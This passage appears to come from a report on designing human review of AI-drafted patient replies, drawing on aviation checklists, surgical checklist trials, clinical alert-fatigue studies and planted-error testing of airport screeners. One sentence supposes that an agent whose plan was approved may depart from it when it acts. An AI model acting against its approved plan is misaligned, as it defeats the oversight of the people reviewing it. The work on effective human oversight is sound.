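The crew of Northwest Flight 255 never ran the taxi checklist, and Degani and Wiener explain how this could happen. Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished the checklist within a minute or two of starting to taxi, but the crew of Flight 255 had to deal with new weather information and check aircraft and runway data during that time. By the time they finished, the plane had passed the part of the airport where pilots normally ran the checklist, and the usual cues for running it were gone.

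The warning system had no electrical power, and investigators could not find out why. Its front panel had a light that would come on and stay on if the unit detected an internal failure. The NTSB reported that the light had not done so, which would make sense if the unit had lost power. The pilots could not tell whether the system was silent because it had no power or because everything was in order.

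Dismukes and Berman (2008) point out in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* that crews in Dallas in 1988 and Madrid in 2008 also took off without setting the flaps and got no effective warning. These crashes do not show that such pairs of safeguards usually fail together, because there is generally no accident when either one works. Pilots have reported abandoning many takeoffs after a configuration warning.

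A review desk can avoid both of Flight 255's failures fairly easily. Software can tie a check to the approve button, so that an interrupted reviewer cannot skip it. It can also show a short status line with each draft, such as "medicines compared with record, 10:42". If the line is missing, the reviewer knows that the medicines have not been checked.

A warning has to name the specific problem, because a generic one such as a red triangle is easier to misread. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 apparently mistook a cabin pressure warning for a warning about takeoff settings. They kept climbing until they lost consciousness, and all 121 people aboard died. They had also run two checklists without noticing that the pressurisation control was set wrongly.

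### Ticking boxes and using the list

The best-known test of checklists outside aviation comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through some before anaesthesia, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics in time and counting instruments.

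In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied hospitals across Ontario, which had told its hospitals to report how often they used a checklist. Both teams compared operations before and after the checklist was introduced and counted deaths in hospital within 30 days or over a similar period.

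| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Death rate before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% (adjusted) |
| Complication rate before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% (adjusted) |

The death rate nearly halved in Haynes's hospitals, but the fall in Ontario was small enough to be due to chance. The Ontario estimate is compatible with anything from about a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a slight increase, so it rules out a halving but not a modest benefit.

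Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied medical error, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the hospitals probably had not really used the checklist. In his view, ticking off the items does not prevent complications unless the team also does what they call for. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps and found that the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, which is some evidence that teams did more than tick boxes. Urbach and colleagues relied on the hospitals' own reports, which put compliance above 90%, but that figure could include teams that ticked the boxes afterwards without discussing every item.

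The gap has other possible explanations. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same months may have contributed to the fall in deaths, and the staff knew that researchers were recording their work. Half of their hospitals were in poorer countries, where the death rate started higher and fell further. In the four richer hospitals it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance and is closer to Ontario's. We can't tell from either study how much of the gap came from box-ticking.

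Both sides of this dispute accept that a high completion rate is poor evidence that people actually use a checklist. It is even poorer evidence in AI review, because software that blocks approval until the reviewer completes a step will always record 100% completion.

### Forced steps with AI

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought forced steps into research on AI advice. Participants saw a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut its carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for the advice, and others had to click to ask for it. These steps reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

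A single item is much easier to judge than a long document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced steps for reviewing the plans that AI tools now produce before they write a draft. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. The researchers put an error into each of three plans, and the matching drafts contained the same errors.

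One group clicked "Proceed" and went straight to its final assessment. A second group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. A third had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth group did both exercises.

People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, who accepted it most often. The assumptions group had the lowest rate, but it did not differ significantly from the group that only clicked "Proceed" after correction for multiple comparisons. Doing both exercises did not work significantly better than doing one, although people rated the combination most helpful.

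The paper also contains a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks, and its results contradict the simple averages. In the model, the odds of a correct judgement in the assumptions group were less than half of those in the "Proceed" group (an odds ratio of 0.45). Accuracy in the model was also higher on the flawed tasks than on the sound ones, the opposite of what the averages show. Both reversals would appear if the model had counted wrong judgements as right ones, but that is only a guess. Until somebody resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence that either exercise works better than a "Proceed" button.

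Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such a step might help. Participants who had concentrated on the draft went back to parts of the plan and source material that they had barely looked at. However, the exercises had no right or wrong answers, so participants could complete them without looking at the source.

### When flagging an error creates extra work

An interface can also discourage checking by accident. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a question like "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" When they thought a figure was wrong, half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

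People who had to type the correct value flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% versus 66%. The gap disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for people's backgrounds and time spent.

Equal accuracy can hide a harmful change in how reviewers decide. Four of the seven scored tables contained an error and three did not, so false alarms and misses counted about equally. Requiring a correction makes reviewers more inclined to approve, which is a problem on a medical desk, where misses do far more harm than false alarms.

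Most review software has this bias because approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means rewriting it. If a rewrite takes three minutes, a reviewer who is only slightly uneasy about a draft has a good reason to approve it. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the answers and another correct the wrong ones. Review software could let a reviewer reject a draft with one click and send it to a colleague, with a note of the reason if the reviewer has one.

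The experiment also tested the effect of early errors. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. Participants received no feedback, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to become more careful. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have had firm views about AI or may have judged each table afresh. The finding strengthens the case for telling reviewers about early errors.

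Attitudes towards AI made more difference than early errors. Among the 1,230 people who had filled in a survey a week earlier, sceptics caught more wrong figures than those with favourable views. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help.

People corrected 82% of figures with garbled digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when spotting the error meant applying the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. Making people look at the source can help them notice a mismatch, but it helps much less with errors that take understanding to recognise.

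### Plans and single commands

Programmers who use Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. The company takes the gap as a sign that people examine plans but click through permission prompts by reflex, though there are several other possible causes.

The simplest explanation for why people reject plans more often than commands is that plans need changing more often. A programmer may also reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach. The study of 1,053 testers shows that people let dangerous commands through, but Anthropic published no comparable test for plans.

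Effort probably contributes too. A plan is in ordinary language and concerns the programmer's own goal, while judging a command can mean working out what a line of code will do. A programmer needs only a sentence to explain rejecting a plan before work begins, but rejecting a command may stall a half-finished job. Permission prompts can also arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, which makes each one feel less important.

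These explanations support asking people a few substantial questions early, but an agent with a good plan can still act badly. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A programmer who reads the plan closely but then approves every command is unprotected if the agent departs from the plan.

For patient messages, the equivalent of a plan is the decision about how urgent the problem is. A reviewer can make that decision in a few seconds, before reading the AI's reply.

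### Rewriting "Please review carefully"

Suppose the desk shows the banner "Please review carefully" with an "OK" button. It takes about two seconds to dismiss, and the correct response is the same for every draft. A better prompt would cover the draft and ask two questions:

1. "Read the patient's message. How soon does this patient need care: today, this week or no visit needed?"
2. "Which medicine is the message about, and at what dose? Copy both from the patient's record, or enter 'none'."

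The software then uncovers the draft and highlights anything that conflicts with the reviewer's answers. She can't copy the answers from the draft, and they differ for each patient. Answering first also makes her less likely to anchor on the AI's version. She answers the questions before deciding whether to approve, so they add the same work to approving as to rejecting.

At 240 words a minute, a 100-word message takes 25 seconds to read. Choosing an answer might take another 5 seconds, and finding and typing the medicine and dose might take 15 if the record is one click away, for a total of 45 seconds per draft. This is plausible given that people in Beck's experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each table after the first three. A careful reviewer would read the message anyway, so the check would add only about 20 seconds for her.

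The two questions would not have caught all four wrong drafts in Biro's study. Typing the medicine's name would expose the misspelling. The question about urgency would give the physician another chance to notice the possible blood clot and the child's diabetic emergency, if she recognised the symptoms. Neither question would expose the out-of-date vaccination advice, because the correct answer is in the current guidance, not in the message or the record. Replies about vaccines would need their own question, such as "What date is on the guidance you checked?"

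If software already compares medicines and doses with the record, the second question is worth asking only when the dose is somewhere software can't read reliably, such as a scanned letter. The urgency question is a better use of the reviewer's time because it depends on judgement. That also means software can't tell whether she chose her answer carefully, so a colleague would need to check a sample of the answers.

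Asking both questions about a draft takes 45 seconds, so doing it for all 200 would take two and a half hours of an eight-hour shift. Few clinics would accept that, and reviewers under that much time pressure would soon find shortcuts. Asking them only about the drafts that the broad alert setting flags, about 23 a shift, would take 17 minutes.

Suppose the questions raised reviewers' catch rate from one third to two thirds, which nobody has tested. Reviewers would catch 1.3 more wrong drafts per shift if they were asked the questions on every draft, and 1.2 more if they were asked only on flagged drafts, because the broad setting flags 3.6 of the 4 wrong ones.

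The same questions could replace the periodic banner and appear on every tenth draft. After a known error, the first set would come five to ten drafts later, like the reminder it replaces. Asking the questions 19 times a shift would take another 14 minutes. Together with the questions on flagged drafts, that comes to about half an hour per shift, or 7% of the reviewer's time.

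## Keeping alerts few enough to be noticed

Spending half an hour per shift on prompts is worthwhile only if the reviewer still reads them after several months. Hospitals have used computer alerts for decades, and clinicians dismiss most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

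### Too many alerts, or the same one too often

People usually blame ignored alerts on alarm fatigue, a term that covers two mechanisms with different remedies. Under overload, a clinician gets more alerts than she has time to sort and misses useful ones, so the remedy is to send fewer. Desensitisation means she has become used to one particular alert, which can happen however few others there are. Replacing or redesigning old alerts should help with this even if the total stays the same.

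Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats. A heavy workload alone did not seem to matter, since clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted reminders about as often as the others.

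Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each to look for desensitisation. If clinicians had been getting used to the reminders, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in people over 65 showed that pattern, and the researchers think acceptance fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

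These results favour overload, but they don't rule out desensitisation. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so they may already have been largely desensitised. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In their own study, clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted reminders more often, which fits neither explanation. The researchers suspect that this reflects patients who take many medicines.

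*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described both mechanisms. Some found it tiring to work out what each alert meant, and others said they had stopped reading alerts they recognised. A few started reading them again after making an error, much as a reviewer might after catching a wrong draft, but the habit of skipping them tended to return. One doctor said, "After a while, you desensitize yourself again."

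### A habit of dismissing

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied one alert from the day a Singapore hospital introduced it. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient whose urinary catheter had been in for a long time, which can cause infections. It stopped if the doctor ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. If the doctor clicked "dismiss", it came back the next time they opened the record.

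Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians saw the alert 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds, though the alert's 19-word guideline takes nearly five seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the 60th. Interns and senior specialists behaved similarly.

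Wang and colleagues gave each physician a habit strength, H, which started at 0 and changed after every alert:

new H = H + α(a − H),

where a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 if she acted on it, and α sets how quickly habits form. With α at 0.05, one of the three values they tried, a physician who dismisses every alert reaches a strength of 0.5 after 14 alerts and 0.95 after 59. If she then acts on one alert, her strength drops only to about 0.90, and some 13 more dismissals bring it back to 0.95. On this model, one careful response after an early error barely weakens an established habit.

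Physicians with a stronger habit of dismissing an alert were more likely to dismiss it the next time. A one-standard-deviation increase in H, the measure of habit strength, was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissal. Habit may not be the cause, though. H is essentially a weighted average of past dismissals, so a physician with a lasting reason to dismiss the alert would also score high. Quick responses aren't clear evidence of habit either, since a familiar alert takes less time to recognise.

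The alert's design probably encouraged the habit, since dismissing took one click and each patient triggered an average of about 35 alerts. It is reasonable to cut repeated alerts first, whichever mechanism leads people to dismiss them, because repeats add to the load, give people practice in dismissing, and usually contain nothing new. Clinicians in Ancker's study who had overridden a reminder once overrode 88% of its later appearances for the same patient.

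The same pattern could occur at the review desk. If a patient with an unusual but correct dose writes every week, a rule comparing the dose with the standard range will flag every reply. Once a reviewer has confirmed the dose, the software should not flag it again unless the prescription changes.

### One hospital, two record systems

In May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its in-house record system with a commercial one. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared outpatient prescribing in the six months before and after the switch. Both systems warned about pairs of medicines that interact, but the new one used a much larger list of pairs. Interaction alerts that interrupted the prescriber rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders.

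| Share of interaction alerts accepted | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 8.4% |
| Medium severity | 29.3% | 7.5% |

The fall from 100% looks worse than it was because the old system blocked prescribers from ordering the most dangerous pairs together, so they had to accept those alerts. The medium alerts are a fairer comparison because prescribers could override them in both systems. Some of the fall in acceptance of medium alerts came from the longer list, which presumably included less important pairs. But acceptance also fell for the same pairs, such as the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach medicine omeprazole, where it went from 29.6% to 8.9%.

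Nine months after the switch, the hospital hid the least severe interaction alerts unless a prescriber asked to see them, which halved the number of interaction alerts that interrupted prescribers. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. This is some evidence that alert volume was not the main problem, but it is weak because prescribers still saw many other medication alerts, such as those about allergies and high doses. The total fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders.

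Wright and colleagues attribute most of the decline to design. The old system warned a doctor as soon as she picked a medicine. The new one warned her only when she signed her orders, after she had done most of the work. It also showed alerts in a batch that she could dismiss with one click, and severe alerts differed from trivial ones only in colour, icon and label.

Changing systems can make alerts less effective. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department where alerts and overrides both became more frequent after it switched drug databases. A clinic should record its alert and override rates before replacing its review software so that it can notice a similar rise.

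### Small gains despite frequent overrides

Alerts that people mostly override can still improve care. The 2009 Cochrane review *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health*, by Shojania and colleagues, combined 28 studies of reminders that appeared while doctors were making decisions. The reminders raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by a median of 4.2 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0.8 to 18.8 points.

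*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) updated that work with 122 trials covering 1.2 million patients. The systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), from 39.4% in the typical control group to about 45%. In the 30 trials that measured whether patients reached a clinical target, such as controlled blood pressure, the share who did rose by a median of only 0.3 points.

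A gain of this size can occur even with a very high override rate. Suppose 100 patients should have a vaccine, and doctors would give it to 39 of them without any help. The software shows an alert for each of the other 61, and the doctors override 90% of them. The remaining six alerts lead to six more vaccinations, which raises the vaccination rate from 39% to 45%. Because the trials measure results per patient and override rates are measured per alert, one can change without the other.

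When there are many alerts, even a modest acceptance rate can lead to many changes. According to *Safer prescription of drugs*, doctors in Catalonia changed the prescription after 28% of safety alerts, which came to 1.2 million changes between 2016 and 2018. Some narrowly targeted alerts have done much better than average. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts for pharmacists, includes a randomised trial of warnings based on comparing a medicine with the patient's laboratory results. Pharmacists dispensed target medicines inappropriately 33% of the time with the warnings and 49% without them.

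The trials of clinical reminders support conditional alerts at the review desk more than periodic banners. A reminder that a patient is due a vaccine points to a specific gap, as the alert "dose differs from record" does, but a periodic banner does not. The size of the gain would not carry over to the review desk, because the clinical reminders mostly prompted care that most patients were missing, whereas 98% of drafts need no change.

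### When an override is right

Overriding an alert is a mistake only if the alert was correct and relevant to the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that 105 of the 1,799 medication alerts shown (5.8%) were both, so a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would have overridden 94% of them.

Some doctors override an alert but still follow its advice in another way. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason, given for a third of the overrides, was "will monitor as recommended". For another 27%, physicians said they would adjust the dose as recommended. They may not have done so. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic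 health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) points out that the doctor must take a further step after the alert has gone, unless the alert itself lets them order the test or change the dose.

Inappropriate dismissals can cause harm even when they are a minority. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harm in 2014, about 5.5 million of them (roughly one in ten) inappropriately. The estimate links those inappropriate dismissals to about 196,600 cases of harm.

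A raw override rate is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's performance. On the broad setting, where 16% of alerts are right, a perfect reviewer would override 84% of them. A manager who ordered her to override fewer than 50% would be asking her to change good drafts.

A more useful check is to have a colleague reread a sample of the drafts that she approved despite an alert. If she overrides alerts without looking, about 16% of those drafts will be wrong, the same as among all flagged drafts, which is about five in a sample of 30. If she checks every draft, almost none will be wrong. A clinic could do this every few weeks without new software.

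### Bedside monitors

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) describes a 12-day count of monitor alarms at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which found an average of 350 alarms per bed per day. One intensive care unit averaged 771 per bed, or about one every two minutes. Staff on a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms in a week, of which 68% were false and another 26% were set off by staff handling patients or equipment. Only about 5% led to a change in treatment. In other studies, between 80% and 99% of alarms were false or clinically unimportant.

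The variety of alarms is a problem in itself. In 1983 an intensive care patient might have had up to six kinds of alarm, and by 2011 there were more than 40. Nurses in one unit could identify only 9 to 14 of its 23 alarms. Designers of review software should therefore limit the number of alert types as well as the number of alerts.

Many monitor alarms come from a patient turning over or a sensor slipping, so the reading may return to normal within seconds. If the monitor waits briefly before it sounds, staff never hear those alarms. Fernandes and colleagues cite several studies in which such delays cut false alarms by 25% to 67%, and a review by Winters and colleagues in which they cut all alarms by 18.5% to 89%. Hospitals can also set alarm limits to suit the patient, so that someone with a naturally slow pulse doesn't trigger a heart-rate alarm all night.

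Fewer alarms help only if staff still respond to real emergencies in time, and counting alarms doesn't measure that. Delaying a slipped-sensor alarm by a few seconds is probably safe, but the right delay depends on how quickly the patient could come to harm.

Delaying an alert can help when it is about the reviewer's haste, but would achieve nothing when it is about a draft, because a wrong dose doesn't correct itself. Suppose an attentive reviewer approves 20 of her 200 drafts each shift faster than the time limit, usually because she has already dealt with the same question. An alert after every fast approval would interrupt her 20 times a shift. If the software waited for three fast approvals in a row, she would see a false alert about once in five or six shifts. A reviewer who rushes 80% of her drafts would still trigger an alert after about five drafts on average.

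### Tiers and hard stops

Tiering means sorting alerts by severity and interrupting people only for the serious ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. Prescribers complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that tiered them and blocked the most dangerous orders outright, and with 10% at the hospital that did not distinguish alerts by severity. The rates were also 29% and 10% for moderately severe alerts, which prescribers could override at both hospitals. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the gap matches the decline in Boston when a weakly tiered system replaced a strongly tiered one.

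A more recent example shows that what each tier requires matters a great deal. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai.

| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
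| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The tiers contained different kinds of error, so the requirement explains only part of the difference. Kwan and colleagues found some support for the middle tier. Gains were 4.8 points larger (interval 0.1 to 9.6) in trials where doctors had to acknowledge the alert and record a reason for not following it than in the other trials. The comparison is between separate trials, and the interval almost reaches zero.

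The passive alerts at the bottom of any tiered scheme will probably have little use. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians responded far more to interrupting alerts than to passive ones. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found randomised evidence only for interrupting alerts. A margin note is suitable for a clumsy greeting in a draft, but a possible blood clot needs an interrupting alert.

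Blocking alerts can also cause harm. The same systematic review mentions an alert that was nearly impossible to override and caused clinically important delays in treatment. A reviewer who can't get past a block in the evening may leave an urgent reply unsent, so even top-tier alerts need a quick way out, such as passing the draft to a colleague on duty.

### Grouping and retiring alerts

Grouping alerts reduces interruptions but can make them easier to dismiss. In Boston, one click cleared a whole batch of alerts about unrelated medicines. It is safer to group alerts that call for the same action. In the study of 1,799 alerts, some patients had several interaction warnings that all led to one recommendation, a heart tracing, because each medicine involved could disturb the heart's rhythm. One alert reading "three medicines affect heart rhythm: check the tracing" would have been enough.

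Nobody appears to have tested grouping by action separately, but Ancker's result on reminders per visit gives a reason to try it. If the 30% reduction applied to each extra reminder, a clinician who got four in a visit would accept them about a third as often as one who got a single reminder. On the desk, a draft with a doubtful dose and low AI confidence should therefore produce one alert, with the dose at the top.

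*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes how the medication safety team at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off every drug interaction alert of intermediate severity. The share of medication orders with an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. The team had hoped that people would also pay more attention to other kinds of alert, but acceptance of alerts about duplicate prescriptions stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly.

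Even the improvement for interaction alerts may be partly due to which alerts remained. Doctors may always have accepted the remaining severe alerts more often, which would raise the average without any change in behaviour. Retiring alerts also meant that doctors accepted fewer of them. Among orders with a single alert, doctors accepted 398 interaction alerts in the five months before the change and 175 in the five months after. Some of the 223 lost acceptances would probably have prevented harm.

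Ancker and colleagues cite another hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts. Removing alerts consistently brings only small gains, which suggests that people are slow to trust alerts again once they have learned to dismiss them. It is easier to start with few alerts than to start with many and remove some later.

Adding an accurate alert can do more good than removing a poor one. In April 2024, pharmacists in Shanghai corrected the dosage rule for a nasal spray commonly given to children. The rule had flagged two to four prescriptions a month before the correction, and it flagged 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors withdrew or changed 85% of the prescriptions it flagged. The hospital's overall rate of stopped prescriptions rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, even though doctors were seeing more alerts. It fell to 33% by December.

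A clinic can use an alert rule's record to decide when to retire it. If a rule has fired 30 times without finding an error, its predictive value is probably below 10%, and after 150 such alerts it is probably below 2%. Thirty alerts without a find are enough to retire a rule for minor errors, but the clinic should wait for 150 if the error is harmful enough to justify an alert at a 2% chance.

### Changing how a warning looks

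If people stop noticing a warning because it always looks the same, changing its appearance might help. The best evidence comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while they viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined during the week but partly recovered overnight, and it declined much less when the warnings kept changing in appearance. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps heeded warnings about app permissions for longer when the warnings' appearance changed.

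Wang and colleagues suggest the same approach for medical alerts, but their study did not test it. Kwan and colleagues found only three trials in which an alert's appearance depended on its urgency, too few to settle the matter. Those trials showed no larger gain than the others (a difference of −0.5 points, interval −11.4 to 10.4). They also tested a different measure, since their alerts changed appearance to show urgency, whereas the security warnings changed only to stay noticeable.

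A designer can combine consistency and variation by applying them to different features of an alert. For example, red could always mean a risk to the patient, while the alert's position and wording change from day to day.

### An alert budget for the review desk

Each alarm in a factory control room once needed its own light and wiring on a panel, so engineers often had to give up an old alarm to add a new one. Digital control systems removed this constraint in the 1980s, and alarms multiplied until operators could not keep up. The process industries responded by setting limits on alarms.

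EEMUA 191, a guideline from a British engineering users' association, rates an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and one every five minutes as manageable. ISA-18.2, an American standard, gives similar figures of about 6 alarms an hour and a maximum of about 12. The stricter limit allows 48 alarms over an eight-hour shift.

The scheme so far has about 23 alerts from the broad setting and 19 periodic sets of questions, or 42 prompts in all. That is within the stricter industrial limit, but time is a tighter constraint. At 45 seconds per prompt, a clinic willing to give 5% of the shift (24 minutes) to prompts has time for 32.

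The easiest way to show fewer prompts is to restart the periodic count after every alert, since a reviewer who has just answered the two questions doesn't need them again a few drafts later. The table covers the case where flagged drafts arrive at random and a periodic prompt appears on the tenth draft after the last alert or periodic prompt.

| Scheme | Alerts | Periodic prompts | Total per shift | Minutes | Wrong drafts that get a prompt, out of 4 |
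|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad setting, separate counts | 23 | 19 | 42 | 32 | 3.6 |
| Broad setting, shared count | 23 | 10 | 33 | 25 | 3.6 |
| Broad setting, alerts only on hasty approvals, shared count | 12 | 14 | 26 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Narrow setting, shared count | 4 | 18 | 22 | 17 | 2.5 |

Sharing the count removes nine prompts with almost no loss. In the third row, the reviewer gets no prompt for the other flagged drafts, but her reading pace suggests she is already checking them.

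The industrial limits apply only partly to reviewers. They are based on how many alarms an operator can handle, but Ancker's study of clinicians showed that willingness to respond does not always follow workload. They also assume that every alarm requires action, whereas 84% of the alerts from the broad setting are false. An hourly average also ignores how alerts cluster. The desk handles about 25 drafts an hour, so even 6 alerts an hour would interrupt about one draft in four. For reviewers, it makes more sense to limit alerts per 100 drafts than per hour, and to allow at most one alert per draft.

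Time therefore allows at most 32 alerts, and how many of them to use should depend on the reviewer's behaviour. A clinic could begin with the broad setting and a shared count, then reread a sample of her overrides every few weeks. If wrong drafts start to appear among them, she has begun to dismiss alerts unread, and the clinic should move to the narrow setting. Alerts from any new rule should fit within the existing total, as they did on the old panels.

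The alert limit should also leave room for extra prompts after an early error. On the narrow setting, the reviewer sees about 22 prompts a shift. If she catches a wrong dose at draft 12 and the clinic switches to the broad setting for the 30 remaining drafts that mention a dose, she will see three or four more, which keeps her within the limit. If the same rule then fires on several drafts in a row, the AI probably has a persistent fault, and the software should hold back that type of draft and send one message to whoever can fix it.

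## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Once a clinic has set up its prompts, it needs to find out whether they help reviewers stop more wrong drafts. Review software usually records how often reviewers approve drafts, how long they spend on each one and how fast they respond to prompts, but not how many wrong drafts they stop.

### Why ordinary records can't settle it

Approval rates barely change when reviewers catch more errors. If a reviewer checks 200 drafts a shift, 4 of them wrong, and she catches 15% of the wrong ones and rejects no good ones, she approves 199.4 on average. If reminders doubled her catch rate, she would approve 198.8. Rejecting one good draft every other shift would lower her average by almost as much.

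A reviewer may spend more time on each draft because she is reading the banner, or because she is looking at the record without taking it in, as the students did in the spacecraft simulation. Response times to prompts can also mislead, as they did with the Tesla drivers.

The clinic cares about the catch rate but can't measure it from ordinary work, because nobody knows how many wrong drafts went out. To find 100 wrong drafts at a 2% error rate, a colleague would have to reread about 5,000, and would probably miss some. When the clinic plants an error, it knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic tested permission prompts this way, swapping one command per person.

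### False bombs in airport baggage

Airports have the longest experience of planting errors in everyday work, though the idea is older. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to remarks Broadbent made in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports test screeners this way with threat image projection. The X-ray system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the planted image disappears and she inspects the bag again in case it also contains a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

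Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They compared screeners' scores on the planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item.

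The planted images were easier to spot, however. Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items and a higher share of the planted images. Their hit rate on planted images also rose to about 90% over the four years, which made it hard to tell good screeners from average ones. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of one airport's planted images were unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that unrealistic images could undermine the method.

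Planted images can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of busy screening and then fell faster as the shift went on. A review desk could plant errors in the same way to decide when reminders should start.

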